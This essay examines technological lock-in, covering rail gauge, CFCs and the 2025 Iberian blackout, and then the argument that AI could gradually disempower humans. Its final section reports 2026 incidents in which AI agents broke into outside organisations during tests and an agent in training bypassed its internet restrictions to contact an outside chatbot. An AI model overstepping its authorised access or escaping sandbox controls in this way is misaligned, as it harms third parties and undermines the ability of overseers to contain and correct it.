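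QWERTY is poor evidence that people get stuck with bad technology. But it doesn't refute Arthur's mechanism, because early accidents may well have decided between layouts of similar quality, and in his model chance matters most when the alternatives are close. In a later paper, Liebowitz and Margolis argued that a past choice is a real economic failure only if people could have known about a better alternative and gained overall by switching to it. By that standard, many technologies people seem stuck with are old choices that aren't worth changing.

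### Changing sides in one night

Driving on one side of the road fits Arthur's mechanism almost perfectly, because the best side to use is whichever one everyone else uses. Hodder chose driving on the left in Britain as an example of something very hard to replace, but Sweden switched from left to right at 5 a.m. on 3 September 1967. The government banned most traffic during the night, and the few drivers on the road stopped shortly before five, crossed carefully to the right and waited for the signal to move on. Workers changed about 360,000 road signs, most of them within a day. Accidents fell at first, probably because people drove cautiously, and returned to their earlier level within about two years.

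No Swede could have switched to driving on the right alone without causing a crash, but the state could set one date for everyone. It also helped that most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, as in the neighbouring countries that drove on the right. Sweden could therefore keep its cars and roads, the most expensive parts of the system, and had to change only signs, junctions, bus doors and habits. Delay would have raised the cost, since the number of cars was growing quickly.

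Ordinary drivers had little control over Sweden's switch to driving on the right. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 per cent of voters wanted to stay on the left, but Parliament decided on the change eight years later. The country as a whole could leave the old system, but drivers who disagreed had to switch too.

### Getting rid of CFCs

Donges and colleagues used the ban on CFCs as evidence that people can overcome an established technology. Manufacturers adopted CFCs from the 1930s because they were safer than earlier refrigerants, some of which were poisonous or flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required richer countries to halve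 their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required them to stop by 1996 and gave developing countries until 2010. Every country has joined, and they have eliminated nearly all production of the substances the treaty covers.

The Montreal Protocol solved the coordination problem by making it unattractive for countries to stay outside the treaty. Members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, and from the early 1990s a common fund paid developing countries' costs of switching. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could negotiate with them and monitor them fairly easily. The largest, DuPont, had the laboratories to develop replacements and could expect to sell them. Refrigerator owners didn't have to give up refrigeration or know which chemicals their machines used.

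One group of replacements, the HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to cut those as well. This fits the pattern Hodder describes, in which one fix requires another. Even so, scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 condition around the 2060s.

### A railway that stayed wide

Spain's railways had some of the same advantages and have mostly not changed. In 1844 a committee of engineers recommended a track width of six Castilian feet, about 1.67 metres, partly because they thought wider track would allow more powerful locomotives. Most of Europe settled on 1.435 metres, so for over a century passengers and freight had to change trains at the French border. The state has owned nearly all of the main network since 1941, and the narrower track is well proven, yet most Spanish track is still wide. The main exception is the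 high-speed lines, the first of which opened between Madrid and Seville in 1992.

Wide track persists in Spain because so much has to change at once. A converted line can't take ordinary trains from the unconverted lines around it, so converting one stretch makes it less useful until its neighbours follow. Since the late 1960s some trains have been able to adjust the distance between their wheels and cross between the two widths, which makes conversion less urgent. The job was much easier in the southern United States in 1886, when crews moved one rail inwards by about three inches (8 centimetres) along some 11,500 miles of track in two days. Spanish rails would have to move about 23 centimetres, too far for most existing sleepers. So a single owner and a good substitute were not enough in Spain. The Swedish and American conversions worked because people could keep the expensive parts of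 the system.

The Spanish government could decide in any year to convert its whole rail network to standard gauge, but every year it has better uses for the money. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, this is not a failure. The existing gauge still limits control, because a choice engineers made in 1844 determines which trains can run to most Spanish towns.

### Collingridge's dilemma, and what he did about it

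In Arthur's model, the subsidy needed to keep technology B competitive grows with A's lead. When A leads by 21, people who prefer B lose only 0.1 units by choosing it, so a small payment would be enough. At a lead of 100, the payment has to be more than 8 units per person, and at 1,000 more than 98. This is why Arthur thinks that standard taxes and subsidies often can't reverse lock-in. A government can intervene cheaply only early on, when it has the least evidence about which technology to support.

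In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control", in which a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is still easy to change, and the technology is hard to change by the time its effects are clear. He advised people to assume that their decisions will turn out to be wrong and to prefer those whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Spanish engineers have applied the idea to railway track by laying sleepers with fixing points for both Iberian and standard gauge, so that a later conversion will mean moving the rails without replacing the sleepers.

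Flexibility also costs money, and the second set of fixing points is wasted if nobody ever moves the rail. A society that avoided every hard-to-reverse commitment could not build a metro or a power grid.

The dilemma also describes technologies becoming harder to change over time, but changing them can still be worth the effort. Nobody foresaw in the 1930s that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and they were in refrigerators, aerosols and foam all over the world by the time Molina and Rowland published their warning. Governments acted late but still managed to phase them out.

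### Winner's proposal: switch it off and see

Collingridge's advice is of little help with systems that already exist. Winner thought reform proposals usually had this weakness, including three that he found attractive: that technologies should be intelligible to non-experts, easy to alter, and judged by how much dependence they create. He noted that people who depend on systems to survive, but don't understand or control them, are not free to change them. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had written that people built technology and can tear it down or modify it at will. Winner called this "almost pure fantasy", because in practice people add to their technologies and seldom dismantle any.

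Winner then proposed taking Seaborg at his word. In what he called "epistemological Luddism", people would disconnect a system for a while to learn from what happens, and only then decide whether to restore it. Epistemology is the theory of knowledge, and the historical Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Winner pointed out that the Luddites asked whether a machine improved the product and whether it improved the work. He did not want machines smashed, and he ruled out any act that would endanger someone's life or safety.

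A group of friends might agree to live without cars, telephones or television for a time and observe their discomfort as a doctor would observe an addict's withdrawal. A school or office might cut one link in its organisation and study the confusion that follows. Winner thought the most significant option was to stop repairing failing systems, such as the ever larger motorway and sewer networks around sprawling cities, and use the opportunity to look for something different.

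The proposal has merits. A month without a device is better evidence of whether a user could live without it than her opinion is. The proposal would also help with the reverse adaptation that Winner worried about, because people could discover which of their wants disappear when the device is gone.

Such a trial can't show what life would be like if everybody left. A family that gives up its car for a month in a suburb without buses learns how hard that suburb is for people without cars, but not what it would be like with buses running and shops close by, because those changes take years. The trial shows how hard it is to leave alone, which lock-in makes harder, and a family could easily mistake this for how hard it would be to leave together. Letting a system decay has the further problem that its poorest users usually have the fewest alternatives.

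### The Iberian blackout as an involuntary test

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electrical power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years. For most of a day, some 55 million people involuntarily went through something like Winner's experiment.

The grid failed because its voltage was too high. Voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power, and operators keep it down by having power stations and devices called shunt reactors absorb what engineers call reactive power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official European investigation, describes several weaknesses that combined that day:

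- Operators had successfully calmed oscillations in the grid earlier on, but their measures also raised the voltage.
- Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they did not respond when the voltage changed.
- Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules asked for, and it cost them nothing.
- Staff had to connect the shunt reactors by hand, and only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32.

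At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 megawatts in the province of Granada disconnected. Plants supplying another 727 megawatts followed at 12:33:16, and plants supplying 928 megawatts at 12:33:17. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, which held the voltage down, so each loss raised the voltage further and more plants shut down to protect themselves. By 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected. Automatic defences had cut off customers, which helps when generation is short but does not lower the voltage.

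The whole sequence took 24 seconds. The operators had a suitable response in the unused reactors, but they could not apply it in that time, so it did not count as control under Chin and colleagues' definition.

A Spanish government committee reported on the April 2025 blackout in June 2025, and the energy minister, Sara Aagesen, presented its findings, according to La Moncloa's *Council of Ministers* (2025). The committee found no single cause and did not assign blame. Enlit World reports that it ruled out a cyberattack and pointed to too little voltage control capacity, grid oscillations, and power plant disconnections that it called "apparently improper".

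The history of one Spanish rule illustrates Collingridge's dilemma. Spain's regulator, the CNMC, took almost five years to approve a procedure that lets renewable plants control voltage. El Periódico's *El Gobierno exime de culpa a la CNMC por el apagón* (2026) reports that Joan Groizard, the state secretary for energy, blamed the delay on companies with an interest in stopping the rule. He also admitted that there had been little urgency because nobody imagined that poor voltage control could black out the whole country. His government had reasons to put the blame elsewhere, and he insisted that the existing rules would have been enough if companies had followed them. Responsibility for the blackout remains unsettled. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that the regulator has calculated its first fines, for minor infringements,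 and has opened only three very serious cases, including one against Redeia, the parent company of the grid operator Red Eléctrica.

#### Starting the grid again

Recovery began within ten minutes. Red Eléctrica (2025) says that the first substation to come back was Hernani, near the French border, which received power from France at 12:43. Elsewhere, operators used "black starts", in which a power station starts without outside supply, feeds a small area, or "island", and then connects to others. Some of the first attempts failed, but by 15:30 eight islands were running in Spain, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission grid was complete again at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00. By 07:00 Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95 per cent of demand.

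The grid is easier to restart than many people feared. It recovered faster partly because other countries' grids were still running, which would not have been the case in a Europe-wide failure.

#### What stopped working

Winner expected a disconnection to expose dependences that nobody had noticed, and the blackout in Spain did. Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues (2025), in *Blackout in Spain*, found that no ambulance service in the country had a plan for a blackout. Traffic lights went out, lifts trapped people, and most petrol stations couldn't pump fuel. In some areas calls to the emergency number 112 would not connect, because mobile phone masts ran only as long as their batteries or generators lasted. Landlines helped less than they once would have, because companies had been replacing copper lines with fibre. Some ambulance crews had older radios that still worked but didn't know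 how to use them, much as the operators Bainbridge described lose the skills they need when automation fails.

During the Iberian blackout, patients who used oxygen machines at home had to find a battery, a gas cylinder or a hospital, and at least one person died when her ventilator stopped. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) note in *SPARC* that data centres kept running on backup power, but traffic at four major Iberian internet exchanges fell by 33 to 70 per cent, and networks in Morocco and Angola were also disrupted.

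Authorities attributed eight deaths directly to the blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal, but the wider toll is less certain. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared deaths with the number expected from earlier years. It estimates 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, mostly among women aged 85 and over. It found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the whole week. One explanation for the weekly result is that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), from Spain's public health institute, had estimated 147 extra deaths, but its range of −35 to 330 includes no effect.

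Even on the lower estimates, Winner's own safety condition would rule out a deliberate national version of the experiment. The blackout also doesn't show whether people could live without a grid, since almost everyone knew it would end and waited for the power to return. It is better evidence of which backups had disappeared while the grid was reliable. Those backups are a middle course between keeping a system and leaving it. A clinic with a generator and a working radio still uses the grid but can manage a day without it.

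Winner imagined people studying a disconnected system and asked whether they would see anything more to do than "plug the whole back together the way it was before". Spain did reconnect the same grid, and has since run it more cautiously, at a cost that Red Eléctrica puts at 783 million euros. Officials have updated the rules on voltage, and companies are to build new machines that steady the grid. The restart itself is harder to improve. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports the CNMC's warning that nobody has ever fully tested the process for restoring supply. Operators can test single power stations, but a complete rehearsal would mean cutting power to the whole country.

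## Whether AI that replaces people changes the answer

Spain got its electricity back within a day because control-room staff and power station crews knew how to restart the grid. Most of the theories considered so far assume that technical systems depend on people in this way, just as people depend on them. Managers gave the composite miners a say because they relied on the miners' cooperation, and in Hodder's double bind people depend on things that depend on people. If AI systems could do most of the work that people do now, both theories would lose part of their basis.

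### What Haff's rules assume

Under Haff's rules of performance and provision, most people do some work that keeps the technosphere going, and in exchange it gives most of them conditions they can live in. In his 2023 handbook entry, Haff states the rules more generally, saying that the parts of a system act to support its survival and that the system enables, compels or rewards them to do so. He calls survival the system's intrinsic purpose, but says this doesn't imply consciousness or intention.

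In this version, the system provides for its parts because it depends on their work. Haff also describes how the side effects of growing energy use, such as new pathogens, cyber weapons and climate change, may come to spread faster than people can adjust. People would then be unable to do the work the technosphere depends on, and it would lose its coherence. That would be a disaster for everyone, but it also implies a limit on the technosphere, which can't last if it changes faster than people can adapt.

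The limit holds only while human work is indispensable. In *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk*, a study of Haff's ideas, Mendes (2021) writes that the technosphere is still not autonomous enough to do without human labour, and that it and its human components still depend on each other.

Haff's definition of a part doesn't require it to be human. According to his Duke University blog, anything that cooperates with other parts to sustain the system counts as a part, whatever its own properties. AI systems could therefore take over people's work. The rule of provision would then lead us to expect the system to supply AI with electricity and cooling, but would give us no similar reason to expect it to supply people with heat and food. This last step is an inference from Haff's rules, although he has acknowledged that nothing guarantees people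 a continuing role if AI becomes widespread.

Horses are a precedent for machines replacing part of a socio-technical system. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s, when they ploughed fields and pulled wagons. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over this work, it had about 3 million. But people, unlike horses, can own property and vote, so the comparison leaves open whether they could keep a system working for them after it stopped needing their labour.

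### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people probably could not. They start from the premise that economies, states and cultures now serve human preferences fairly well, though far from perfectly, and that they don't do so automatically. Their argument doesn't require machines to rebel or AI capabilities to jump suddenly.

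People keep these systems serving them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but also because the systems depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more, although it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen it missing. In their example, farmers, hauliers and baristas supply a cup of coffee mostly out of self-interest, and customers can pay for it mainly because they earn money by doing useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy and payments for labour about 60 per cent. An economy that depends this much on people can hardly function without responding to what they want.

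States depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Suppose a government collects 60 units of tax from wages, and schools that cost 5 units raise wages by a tenth. The schools bring in 6 more units of tax and pay for themselves. If AI companies come to supply most of the revenue and wage taxes fall to 10 units, the same schools bring in only 1. Voters may still want the schools, but the government no longer has a financial reason to fund them.

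The argument about culture borrows from evolution. Ideas and customs have always needed human hosts, so an ideology that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that produce ideas and pass them on to each other could remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a hostile and emotional character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The example is weak, since the harm was small and people did most of the spreading.

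The next premise is that AI will weaken this dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. AI may be able to do both. Companies that keep people in charge of every decision would then fall behind those that don't, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. Expectations add to the pressure, because people have less reason to train for a job they think a machine will soon do, and firms have less reason to train them. Wages may not fall early enough to serve as a warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, they rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete.

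AI could also make existing faults worse. Companies already test many versions of a product to learn which one people find hardest to stop using, and AI could search for human weaknesses much faster.

Finally, the losses reinforce one another. The state can correct the economy and culture can restrain the state, but the economy can influence the state, and the state can influence culture, just as well. Tobacco companies used their money to influence both policy and public attitudes for decades. A remedy in one place can also move the problem to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, people are fed, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their work.

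Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art and reach more people than before but remain marginal in the states around them. In the absolute case, people can no longer secure necessities such as food or land, because AI-run businesses outbid them.

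### How much depends on being needed

The weakest premise is that people keep control mainly because others depend on their work. Pensioners in rich democracies supply little labour, yet governments spend more on them than on almost any other group, largely because they vote. Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before then. So votes and laws can protect people even when their work isn't needed.

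Kulveit and colleagues could reasonably answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that Norway still taxes its citizens. Neither side can point to a real case, because no country has ever had a whole population that its economy didn't need. The examples do show that it matters how people come to be unneeded. A country that writes strong rights into law while its workers still have bargaining power is in a better position than one that waits.

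The Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues' framework relies on societal systems being aligned enough now to correct themselves, and that if this is wrong, the rest of the framework needs re-examination. Kulveit and colleagues say they don't claim these systems fully satisfy people. The objection still matters, though it affects their remedies more than their warning. If governments already respond poorly to their citizens, people have less influence to lose, but also less to rely on when they try to prevent the loss.

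### Losing control when nobody gains it

Chin and colleagues argue that humans can lose control without AI gaining any. Disruption can be enough, and it can come from systems far less capable than a superintelligence. Readers may take the word "disempowerment" to mean that somebody else gains the power. Melman would have looked for the people who gained it, and many writers on AI look for a machine that did.

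Their argument follows from their definition of control as setting goals and reliably achieving them, so anything that breaks a requirement for control reduces it, whether or not anyone else benefits. Suppose a town council asks residents about a new bypass and receives 40,000 letters, nearly all written with AI and many from people who don't exist. The sensing part of the council's control loop has failed because it can no longer tell what residents want, and it may build a road that hardly anyone supports. The residents have lost some control over their town, but no AI system has taken charge, and the people who sent the letters may not have wanted that road either.

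Melman was therefore wrong to treat control as something that one group always takes from another. This also makes Kulveit and colleagues' scenario easier to imagine, because no single group or AI system has to end up in control. More and more of an economy's output might go to ends that no person chose and no AI system planned.

The same definition also provides a defence. Chin and colleagues hold that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one, and that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Someone who loses her job but has a secure income and time for her family has lost control over her work and perhaps gained control over her life. That depends on whether she could do anything if the income stopped, because otherwise she has what she wants only as long as somebody else keeps supplying it.

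### Feeling more capable

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that people would notice a gradual loss of influence. In spring and summer 2025, the researchers interviewed 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, mostly in their homes and offices. All but a few used chatbots daily, and the researchers asked what the technology had changed in their lives.

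Most felt more capable. A man used a photograph to find out how to fix a door, and a woman credited AI with her better pay and the new respect of her male colleagues. A parent of an autistic son could now judge whether clinicians knew what they were talking about. People with unstable lives and little support from family or friends tended to report the largest gains.

Few felt any more able to influence the labour market, the government or AI itself. An actor and support worker in Germany said of AI's effects on society, "I can't stop it." Beacock and colleagues conclude that a greater sense of one's own agency is not enough for lasting agency at scale.

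Serious errors rarely put people off. One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her it was nearly done. It failed ten hours before the meeting and she had to make the presentation herself, but she kept using it because of everything else she felt it had done for her. People who judge a system by how capable it makes them feel may not notice if they are losing the ability to do without it, although several participants worried about this.

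The study has limits, most of which Beacock and colleagues acknowledge. The sample was small and consisted mainly of early adopters, who mostly used chatbots rather than systems that act on their own. Google paid for the research, and several of the researchers work there. The interviews recorded what people felt, so they can't show whether the gains were real or whether the participants' choices were changing institutions in ways they couldn't see. Most people probably felt powerless over the labour market before chatbots too. The study is good evidence that a person can feel more in control of her own life without feeling more in control of society, but it doesn't show that AI has reduced anyone's influence.

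### Why the loss would have to last

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible", which is the part of their argument that most needs support. In their October preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat permanent disempowerment as two claims, that people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and that they have no realistic way of ever getting it back. Evidence for the first claim isn't evidence for the second. People often delegate decisions and later take them back, so dependence alone doesn't show that a loss of influence is permanent.

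A loss of influence is likely to be permanent only if it also quickly reduces the chance of reversing it. If people who have lost their influence have a 10 per cent chance of regaining it each decade, the chance that they have regained it is 65 per cent after one century and 88 per cent after two, and it keeps rising towards certainty. If the chance instead halves each decade, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the chance that they ever regain it is only about 19 per cent.

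Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why the chances might shrink. People who no longer earn have less money to campaign with. A government with automated police and surveillance needn't worry that its officers will refuse an order, and may be able to stop a protest before it starts. But nobody knows how fast the chances would shrink or whether they would settle at a low but steady level. If they did settle, the loss could last for generations without being permanent.

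Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a loss of control could become hard to reverse without anyone using force. An organisation can still have the legal right and physical means to switch off an AI system but be unable to do so because it has no other way to run its hospital or payments. They recommend independent backup systems, people who still have the old skills, and tested procedures for changing over. The Iberian blackout suggests that organisations tend to let backups and skills lapse while a system works well. But they can rebuild them, so this dependence is partly a matter of policy.

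### Whether people would put up with it

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the broadest criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out feedback that would slow the decline, above all organised resistance. They therefore describe a society that slides into disaster without meaningful opposition. As examples of resistance, he cites the Luddites, the farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He thinks the people whose jobs AI threatens may organise better than earlier workers did, because they are often highly skilled.

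He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government controls its companies and public debate more tightly, so AI will probably spread at different speeds and with different results. He adds that predictions of disaster can turn out wrong because they prompt people to act. He uses "social singularity" for the point when reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

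Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict, but they do ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Jedlička's own account partly supports them, because he expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, to defend it.

Jedlička's historical cases have a more serious problem. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, as the Californian tomato growers needed their pickers until the harvester arrived. The Luddites had no such leverage, because machines could already do their work, and they soon lost. Past resistance is therefore a good guide to the years before AI could do most people's work, but a poor guide to the time after. People who want protection have to get it while employers and governments still need them.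 Jedlička's objection is strongest against the idea that nobody will try to get it.

Jedlička's point about different countries affects whether a loss of human control would be permanent. If even one large society kept its people in charge, it could show others how to recover, provided it could withstand competition from states that had automated more. Jedlička doesn't predict which way this would go. He says society might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and warns that escaping past technological traps doesn't guarantee escaping this one.

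Some writers expect AI to increase human control. In *Taming the Technosphere in an Age of AI Ascendency and Information Plenitude*, Turner (2025) proposes that reining in the technosphere will take new technologies that can collect and act on vast amounts of data. In Ashby's terms, such tools would give regulators more responses to disturbances such as rising emissions. But like cruise control, they would strengthen the control of whoever sets the target, which leaves open Kulveit and colleagues' question about who that will be.

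### The developers as a test

Kulveit and colleagues predict that decision-makers who resist the pressure to hand work over to AI will eventually lose out to those who don't. The companies that build AI are a useful test case for whether competition leaves so little choice, because they compete intensely and know the risks better than most.

The first event of 2026 fits the prediction. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it dropped the promise, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company gave up an unusually explicit commitment because others might not stop. This shows how competition affects promises, but not yet what a company does when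 something goes wrong.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. So companies can pause despite competition, even without an agreement. But both pauses were short and covered only part of the companies' work, and on 3 September OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

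OpenAI's next pause went further. On 20 September an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then halted other training of its most capable models, along with much of their testing and use. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), links the decision to earlier incidents and says that OpenAI will resume only when it is confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reports that the company cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. Google announced a new frontier model two days after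 that report, so OpenAI accepted a risk of falling behind.

These pauses show that developers can sometimes stop despite competition, but they are less relevant to gradual disempowerment. An AI agent that breaks into another company creates legal and commercial trouble for its maker, so self-interest and caution both favour a pause. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, every system does what its owner asked, so a firm that replaces its accountants with software that works well has no incident to respond to and a clear reason to continue.

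Developers have also asked to slow down together. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models.

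Anthropic took the first step alone but left the pace of development to an agreement, as we would expect if slowing down alone put a company at a disadvantage. This resembles lock-in because nobody wants to move first. But a joint slowdown would be harder to maintain than Sweden's switch to driving on the right. Once everyone had switched, no driver gained by going back to the left, whereas a company that secretly kept training would gain a lead. An agreement would therefore need inspections and penalties, as the Montreal Protocol needed its trade restrictions.

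Governments have not supplied these so far. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. In early October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026), and New York's city council questioned witnesses from AI companies and former employees about the risks (KSAT, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026).

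This is the kind of reaction that Jedlička says gradual scenarios leave out, and it came before AI had replaced most people's work. It falls well short of his social singularity, because neither the accord nor the hearing requires any company to change what it is doing. Both were also about keeping AI systems within the limits their makers set, so a company could meet every commitment in the accord and still replace most of its staff.
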